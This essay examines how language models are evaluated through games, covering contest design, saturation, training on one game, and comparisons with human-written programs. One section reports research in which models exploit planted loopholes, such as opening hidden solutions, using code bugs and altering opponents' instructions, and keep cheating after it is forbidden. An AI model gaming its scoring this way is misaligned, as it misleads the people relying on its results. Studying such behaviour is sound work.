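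Such a routine does not favor any model if they all know it, particularly when the software assigns roles at random. But it makes the game less informative, because it decides many games that the players' other skills would otherwise decide.

A program can screen out games with the crudest problems. Shadarevian and colleagues' generator rejects a game if one seat wins more than 65% of decided deals when both players move at random. With this and several other checks, it accepted 2,000 of 12,351 candidates. But players who move at random would never discover a routine that requires a seer and a doctor to cooperate, so organizers also need trials with capable players.

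### When the code differs from the rules

The written rules of chess leave little room for dispute, but in a tournament between models, software enforces them. If the software contains a mistake, the models are playing a slightly different game from the one in the instructions.

After the tournament of generated betting games, Shadarevian and colleagues found a serious bug in the software and 12 rulebooks that gave the wrong time for deducting a hidden cost. Both players faced the same mistakes, and when the researchers replayed the affected games with corrected software and text, no model moved by more than one place in the ranking. Such errors can still distort a result, because a model that plans carefully around the written rule may lose to one that pays less attention to it.

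A player may also deliberately exploit a fault in how a task is scored, getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is hard to measure because somebody usually has to read through long records and decide whether a model cheated, and that judgment may be unreliable. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the loopholes themselves. They added a simulated file system to 21 games from TextArena and hid opportunities to cheat in it. Because they knew where each one was, their software could automatically record whenever a model used it.

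They tested 12 models, with five runs of three consecutive games in each setting. The table shows the share of runs in which a model used a loophole at least once:

| Loophole | Games | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden copy of the solution | 13 | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% (Grok 4.1 Fast) |
| A bug in the game's code | 5 | 34.8% | 8% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 50% (Qwen3.6 Plus) |
| Access to the opponent's instructions | 8 | 17.5% | 0% | 60% (GLM-5.1) |
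| A way to change what the opponent is told | 8 | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |

The average over all four types of loophole was 17.2%, with models ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's result for one type was a poor predictor of its results for the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the bugs less than any other model but was by far the most likely to interfere with its opponent. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since each model's figure for bugs comes from only about 25 runs.

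In further experiments with five of the models, cheating generally became more common as the puzzles got harder. Explicitly forbidding it reduced cheating but did not eliminate it. Threatening to replace a model if it lost had little effect, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less under pressure. When a model kept its memory between games, it almost always cheated again after the first time.

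The software counted a model as cheating as soon as it opened the hidden solution, even if it was only looking around and never used what it found. The researchers also made the loopholes easy enough to find, so these rates do not show how often models cheat in ordinary tournaments. In the first Game Arena study, models had no tools and could only return a move as text, so they had much less opportunity to interfere with the software. They could still have benefited from a bug triggered by a normal move.

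The risk that a model will win by a shortcut is greater when it can use a computer during the game. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 gamed a chess test of this kind (cited in Thaman, 2026, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*).

Better software can prevent much of this behavior. Thaman gave 13 models office-style computing tasks, such as processing data, with tempting shortcuts. Simple safeguards, such as restricting which files a model could open, cut the rate of cheating from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the success rate. The same precaution applies to games, where a model should have access only to what it needs to choose a move.

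### Training for one game

A developer can get a misleading score without a loophole by training a model on the game. In the MindGames contest, for example, a small model with special training finished ahead of entries based on GPT-5.

KinGPT, from *Generalization or Memorization?* (Tang, 2026), is an extreme example. It is a tiny language model with 25 million parameters, trained only on chess positions and the best move in each. On puzzles that require checkmate within three moves, it found the right move in 84.6% of positions. ChessGPT, which has about 120 times as many parameters and learned from chess games, puzzles and commentary, found it in 27.9%. Tang had removed the test positions from KinGPT's training puzzles, so it was not repeating stored answers. But KinGPT can only choose chess moves, so a reader who took the puzzle score as a measure of reasoning would rank it far too high.

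Such narrow skill may not even carry over to other positions in chess. Tang trained another version only on positions from games between chess engines, and it found the right move in 2.2% of the puzzle positions. But this version was trained on far fewer positions than the main one, which may explain much of the difference in accuracy.

Some of Game Arena's games would be easy to train on. Plomecka and colleagues note that researchers solved Four in a Row in 1988 and checkers in 2007, working out perfect play from the starting position. A developer could therefore generate as many perfect games as it wanted. Game Arena also publishes its code and game records. Outsiders need these to check the results, but developers can also use them for training. No one can tell from the ratings alone whether any developer has done this.

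### Does practice at games improve other reasoning?

Training on games would be less of a problem for evaluators if it also made models better at other things. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having small language models play against themselves at three simple games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker), and a negotiation game.

The same model plays both sides, and training strengthens whatever led to a win. Since some roles are easier than others, the software first adjusts each result:

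adjusted result = result − average result for that role in that game

Suppose a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and the first player in tic-tac-toe has averaged +0.3. Subtracting that average makes a win by the first player count as +0.7 and a loss as −1.3, so the model gets less credit for winning from the easier side. Without this adjustment, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

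Liu, Yu and colleagues then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no problems from those subjects. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised it to 43.4%. When they instead trained the model to imitate a stronger model's play in 25,000 games, the score rose to only 39.7%.

This is good evidence that practice at games can help with other tasks, but the benefit varied a lot between models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions, gained only 2.0 points. The Qwen model had no such training, so part of its larger gain may have come from learning to reason in writing and finish with a clear answer. Many other kinds of practice might also teach those skills. All the models were small by current standards, and the strongest models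 already have extensive training in reasoning, which may leave them less room to improve.

*Stratagem* (2026) is more skeptical about this type of training. It argues that a model whose only feedback is wins and losses learns tricks specific to the game, because a general method earns no more credit than a trick that wins equally often. Its training procedure gives extra weight to reasoning that could apply elsewhere, and the paper reports strong gains in mathematics, general reasoning and programming. If the argument is right, training a model only to win will improve its game rating much more than its other abilities.

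A game rating can mislead even when training on the game improves a model's other abilities. Suppose two laboratories have equally good models, and one trains its model on poker until the model gains 300 rating points. If the training also raises the model's mathematics score by two percentage points, some skill has transferred, but the poker rating still greatly exaggerates the difference between the two models.

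### Games that stay hidden or keep changing

One answer to this problem is to make the exact game impossible to practice, and the generated betting games show that this can work. Shadarevian and colleagues used the same software to build six quite different games, including a board game, a market and a negotiation. For ten models, the ranking from the betting games had a correlation of 0.95 with the combined results in the new games. The correlation was still 0.90 after the researchers accounted for the models' ratings on Arena, the public voting site, although with so few models the true value could be as low as 0.34. The betting games seem to measure something that carries over to other games and that Arena's votes do not fully capture.

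A developer could still train a model on thousands of games from the same generator. The next test would use different games, but the model would be used to their style, with the same kinds of cards, bets and bonuses. As a further precaution, *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) invents rules that contradict normal expectations. In one of its games, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch instead of working hard. Ten of its games repeat the same situation in every round, while ten others change the situation but keep the underlying rule. A model that has only memorized a winning series of actions can succeed in the first ten but should fail in the others.

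Outsiders can't check a secret game for bugs, unfair prompts or easy routines. An organizer could get some of the benefits of both secrecy and openness by keeping a game secret until all the current models have played it, then publishing the code and the records. Developers could then train the next models on that game, so the organizer would need a new one for the following round.

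## Does competition keep the test hard as models improve?

A test with an answer key has a maximum score of 100%, but a contest has no such limit because a stronger entrant can always beat the current leader. *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) describes competition between models as a learning signal that "doesn't saturate", and Murphy makes a similar claim for Agent Island.

Game Arena's results so far fit the claim that competition keeps the test hard as models improve. GPT-5.5 led the first ten-game ranking, but four newer models had overtaken it by November 2026. The new leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, has an expected score of 69% against GPT-5.5. The games showed that the newer models were better without anyone having to write harder questions.

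Competition keeps the test hard only as long as a better model can win more often, and it no longer can once the best players are close to perfect. Even before then, a ranking shows only which models are ahead.

### When both sides play perfectly

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give a player the same expected result. If the rules treat both sides alike, that result is an even split. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses at random will on average win as often as they lose, whether the opponent also chooses at random or always plays rock, so playing more rounds won't show which player is better. Chess is less extreme because a perfect player would punish many of a weak player's mistakes, but two perfect players would still score equally.

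Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, conclude from this that games are "not immune to saturation", even if no test material leaks into training data. Their example is Colonel Blotto, one of the games in the MindGames contest. They had ten open-weight models, most of them small, play it and four other games in every possible pairing. The scores run from 0 for the worst possible result in a game to 100 for the best:

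| Game | What the players do | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonel Blotto | Divide troops among battlefields; the larger force wins each one | 48.5 | 50.6 |
| Vickrey auction | Bid in secret; the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid | 69.4 | 74.3 |
| Chicken | Dare or give way; the worst result is when both dare | 69.6 | 87.5 |
| Stag Hunt | Go for a large prize that takes both players, or a small safe one | 56.1 | 77.2 |
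| Cournot duopoly | Choose how much to produce; the price falls as total output rises | 7.8 | 48.9 |

The ten models performed almost equally well in Colonel Blotto. We would expect this if they all played close to equilibrium, but Mammadli and colleagues argue the point from theory and did not measure how close to equilibrium the models were. Models that all divided their troops in the same poor way would also perform equally well against each other.

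They recommend games that are not zero-sum, because such games can have many equilibria with very different results for the players. In an equilibrium of Chicken, one player dares and the other gives way, and the one who dares does better. Models could therefore all play sensibly and still get different scores.

Those differences may not reflect skill, though. In Chicken, one version of IBM's Granite model dared in 96% of rounds and scored 69.6, while a smaller version never dared and got the highest score, 87.5. The larger version would have done much better against opponents that always gave way. In the Cournot game, the Llama and Qwen models competed aggressively, while most of the Granite and Mistral models restricted production. This difference in playing style partly explains the wide range of scores in that game.

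A game can also saturate without being zero-sum. In a Vickrey auction, a player can't do better than bidding what the item is worth to it, whatever the others do. The smallest Granite model always bid this amount and came first, ahead of models more than 20 times its size. Once every model learns to bid this way, the auction will no longer separate them.

### Checkers and Four in a Row

Two of Game Arena's ten games are solved, meaning that researchers know the result of perfect play. Plomecka and colleagues list what is known about each game and stress that "solved" describes the game, not how well the models play it. The last column below, calculated from their ratings, gives the top model's expected score against the second.

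| Game | Known result of perfect play | First against second |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Draw | 57% |
| Four in a Row | Win for the first player | 62% |
| Lines of Action | Known only for boards smaller than Game Arena's | 71% |
| Chess | Known only for endings with up to seven pieces | 75% |
| Dots and Boxes | Known only for some small boards | 75% |

Two perfect checkers players would draw every game. In Four in a Row, the player who moved first would win every game between two perfect players. Game Arena has players swap places, so each would win half the games. In both cases, the players would get equal ratings.

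The gap would close gradually as play improved. Imagine that one checkers player is slightly better than another and never loses to it, but draws more and more of their games. The table shows the rating gap this produces and roughly how many games it takes for the lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out luck:

| Share of games drawn | Better player's score | Elo gap | Games needed |
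|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 191 | 4 |
| 80% | 60% | 70 | 16 |
| 90% | 55% | 35 | 36 |
| 98% | 51% | 7 | 196 |

Game Arena plays at most 40 checkers games per pair, so once two players drew a little over 90% of their games, their results against each other would no longer show which was stronger. Results against weaker opponents could show a difference for longer if one player punished mistakes more reliably.

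The models have not reached that point. Checkers is a draw with perfect play, but Claude Opus 5 won all four of its games against GPT-5.6 Sol. In Four in a Row, a perfect player who moves first always wins, but Gemini 4 Carbon's 62% in the earlier table implies that its closest rival, Gemini 4 Argon, made mistakes when moving first. Even if Carbon won every game in which it moved first, it would still need about a quarter of the points from the games in which Argon did to reach that score.

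Five games are too few to conclude that the narrow leads in the two solved games are an early sign of saturation. Saturation is clearer in tic-tac-toe, a much simpler game. Gemini 3 Flash played it almost perfectly in Rada and Lisý's experiments, so two players that good would draw nearly every game.

A saturated game would also affect Game Arena's combined ranking. Every game has a tenth of the weight, whether or not it still separates the models, and Plomecka and colleagues name this as a limitation. If the best models all drew with each other at checkers, those draws would bring their overall ratings closer together until the organizers replaced the game.

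### Ahead of whom?

The other limit is that ratings are relative, so they hide progress that all the models make together. Old models reduce this problem because a model with fixed weights doesn't improve, so a newcomer's results against it show real progress. Game Arena relies on this when it keeps the average rating of 15 unchanged models constant. But when a new model beats an old one almost every time, their games reveal little about how much better it is. Old models also leave the pool. Six, including o3 and GPT-5 mini, left in early October 2026 before they could play some of the newest entrants. Researchers then have to compare old and new models through intermediate ones, which works only if the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold.

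Even a long chain of such comparisons only measures language models against one another. To find out whether the best model plays well by any other standard, researchers need an outside opponent of known strength. In chess, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used the engine Stockfish at several skill levels. Many games have no such engine, so researchers have used human players and human-written programs instead.

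### Models that write the players

Yang and colleagues tried both a contest between models and a comparison with human work. In CodeClash, models write programs that play games for them. The six games include poker, a tank battle and Core War, in which small programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer.

A tournament has 15 rounds. In each round, each model gets up to 30 turns to edit its program. The programs then play each other, and each model receives the records of those games. A model keeps no information from earlier rounds except what it has written into its own files, and it can't see its opponent's code.

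Eight models played 1,680 tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 1389 Elo points, on a scale centered at 1200, ahead of GPT-5 with 1360 and o3 with 1343. Sonnet 4.5 won 69.9% of its tournaments but no rounds against a program written by a human expert, a gap that the ranking alone does not show.

The experiment also provides evidence on whether opponents make a test harder by adapting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those right after a loss. This is partly because losses are more common against strong opponents, but the models also made poor use of the game records. For all but the two Claude models, more than 65% of rounds ended with edits that nothing the model had seen could justify. GPT-5 judged whether the edits were justified, and it agreed with human reviewers in 91 of 100 sampled cases.

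Letting models read their opponents' code did not help much either. When Yang and colleagues allowed this in Core War, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at the code in 99.3% of rounds and won slightly fewer rounds than it had without access, while GPT-5 looked in only 12.8% and won slightly more. An opponent that can't learn from its defeats adds less difficulty than one would expect from the argument for competition. But these models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better.

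### Climbing a ladder of human programs

To measure more precisely how models compare with human programmers, Yang and colleagues built ladders of human-written programs for two of the games, with 58 programs for the robot-fighting game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War. They ranked each game's programs from weakest to strongest by having them all play each other. A model starts with a copy of the weakest program and improves it as it climbs. It plays seven rounds against each opponent and moves up if it wins most of them, including the last, though an appendix gives a lower threshold of three wins. The model's result is the highest position it reaches in five attempts.

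The table compares these results with the same models' ratings against other models:

| Model | RobotRumble rating | Highest of 58 programs beaten | Core War rating | Highest of 264 programs beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1423 | 43rd | 1641 | 205th |
| GPT-5 | 1293 | 51st | 1199 | 201st |
| GPT-5 mini | 1092 | 57th | 926 | 260th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1044 | 54th | 1043 | 233rd |

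The two kinds of ranking put these four models in nearly opposite orders in both games, although Yang and colleagues call them broadly consistent. In Core War, the ratings imply that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a 98% chance of winning a tournament against GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 mini climbed 55 places higher on the ladder.

The two tests differ in several ways that could explain this. A model on the ladder faces opponents that never change, and it keeps improving one program over dozens of matches instead of 15 rounds. One failure ends the climb, and most attempts ended because the model lost the final round against an opponent, not because it lost most of the rounds. Counting only the best of five attempts also favors models whose results vary a lot. The choice of programming tools mattered little. In a check with three of the models, using a different set changed no result by more than two places.

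The best model in a contest may not be the one closest to human experts. A developer who wanted a program that beats known opponents would have chosen the wrong model by following the contest ranking.

The ladder brings back the problem that contests were supposed to solve, because it has a highest possible score. Any model that finished it would get that score, so the ladder couldn't show which of those models was better. No model finished either ladder, but GPT-5 mini beat the second-strongest RobotRumble program, which left only one above it.

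### StarCraft programs with an hour to prepare

StarSkirmish uses harder opponents. A language model gets one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. The model starts with a skeleton program that only gathers resources. It can play practice games during the hour and read the records to find out what went wrong.

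The first version, which McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, published in September, mixed a contest with a fixed yardstick. Fifty programs by ten models played each other as well as nine competitive human-written programs and three simple demonstration programs. The software fitted Elo ratings to all the games and used them to predict each model's average win rate against the 12 fixed opponents. It then converted this prediction, G, into a score:

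score = 100 × (G of the model − G of the weakest demonstration program) / (G of the best human-written program − G of the weakest demonstration program)

A score of 100 meant the model's programs were as strong as Stardust, the best human-written program. This scale is easier to interpret than an Elo rating. But each model-written program played 294 of its 366 games against other model-written programs, so a model's score still depended heavily on which other models took part.

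The second version, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), removed this dependence by having the models' programs play fixed opponents instead of each other. Each program plays 18 games against each of 13 opponents, and its score is the share of games it wins. A new model can join without anyone replaying old games, and a score should mean the same next year as it does now.

GPT-6 Astra came first of nine models in October 2026, clearly ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed, practically tied with scores between 37 and 39. GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written programs, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain, which puts it roughly 450 Elo points behind them.

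McPheeters takes this as a sign that the test is far from saturated. That was true in October, but a low score doesn't guarantee that a test will stay hard. The best scores on SWE-bench Pro were also low, then more than tripled in eight months. The one-hour limit also holds the models back, so the results don't show what they could do with a week. McPheeters plans versions with much more time. But the comparison with human programmers favors the models, because the games use only three small maps and real tournaments are considerably harder.

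### What a fixed opponent can't guarantee

Unchanging opponents are a constant standard only if the rest of the test stays the same. Between the two versions of StarSkirmish, McPheeters switched from one shared harness to each company's own programming tool, raised the reasoning effort and added PurpleWave to the opponents. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place in September, but three weeks later Astra was clearly ahead. Any of these changes could explain Astra's lead.

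A model can also prepare for fixed opponents. All 13 were available for practice during the hour, and the strongest predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven best. Some of the score may reflect tactics that work against those particular programs. Alternatively, the better models may have been better at choosing whom to practice against, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 while practicing almost entirely against weaker opponents. McPheeters could check whether scores depend on such tactics by keeping a few strong programs out of the practice games and using them only for scoring.

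Luck in writing the program also affects the results. Each model had five separate attempts, and Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst were 18 points apart, compared with nine for GPT-6 Astra. Playing more games would not reduce this variation, because it comes from the programs themselves. Reducing it would require more attempts, each of which takes another hour.

Finally, an absolute score in StarCraft is not a definitive measure of programming ability. Across the nine models, the scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely reported summary of other benchmarks. McPheeters suggests the correlation is low because companies tune their models for the best-known tests, but StarCraft may also require different skills.

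### Human experts and fixed goals

People are the most natural baseline, but they are hard to standardize. KradleBench, a set of Minecraft tests from November 2026, compares models with a human expert. The expert came first in combat but second overall, so whether the models had caught up depended on which score was used. A single expert is also an imprecise baseline, since another might do better or worse. TextArena's "Humanity" entry has the opposite weakness, because it averages over whoever happens to visit the site.

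Some games have a goal that doesn't require an opponent of known strength. In Minecraft, the traditional goal is to defeat the Ender Dragon, which takes many steps, such as making tools, crossing into another world and finding an underground stronghold. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of the model only this goal. The copies divided the work among themselves and wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters. They died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

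This result is meaningful without a ranking because the team either kills the dragon or doesn't. But it comes from a single run on the "Easy" setting, so we can't tell how often the team would succeed. Once several models can kill the dragon reliably, only the time taken, the number of deaths or a harder setting will distinguish them.

### Choosing between a rival and a yardstick

A contest is enough for someone who wants whichever of several models does best against the others. A company that needs an agent to negotiate with other companies' agents is close to this situation, since its results will depend on the agents it faces. A contest also stays useful longer than a fixed test, as long as the game is complex enough that the best models keep making mistakes.

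Other decisions need an outside standard. A ranking of models can't show whether any of them is good enough to work unsupervised, or whether they have overtaken human experts. To measure progress over several years, researchers need opponents that stay the same and remain available, but old language models are often changed or withdrawn.

Organizers can combine the two by keeping a few programs of known strength in the pool permanently. When models start to beat them almost every time, the organizers can add stronger ones and let both sets play for a while, so that old and new results stay comparable.

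Checkers and Four in a Row may be the first games in which contests no longer separate the best models. But because both games are solved, testers can still measure each model on its own against a program that plays perfectly. The share of checkers games that a model draws against such a program, or of Four in a Row games that it wins when it moves first, shows how close it is to perfect play.
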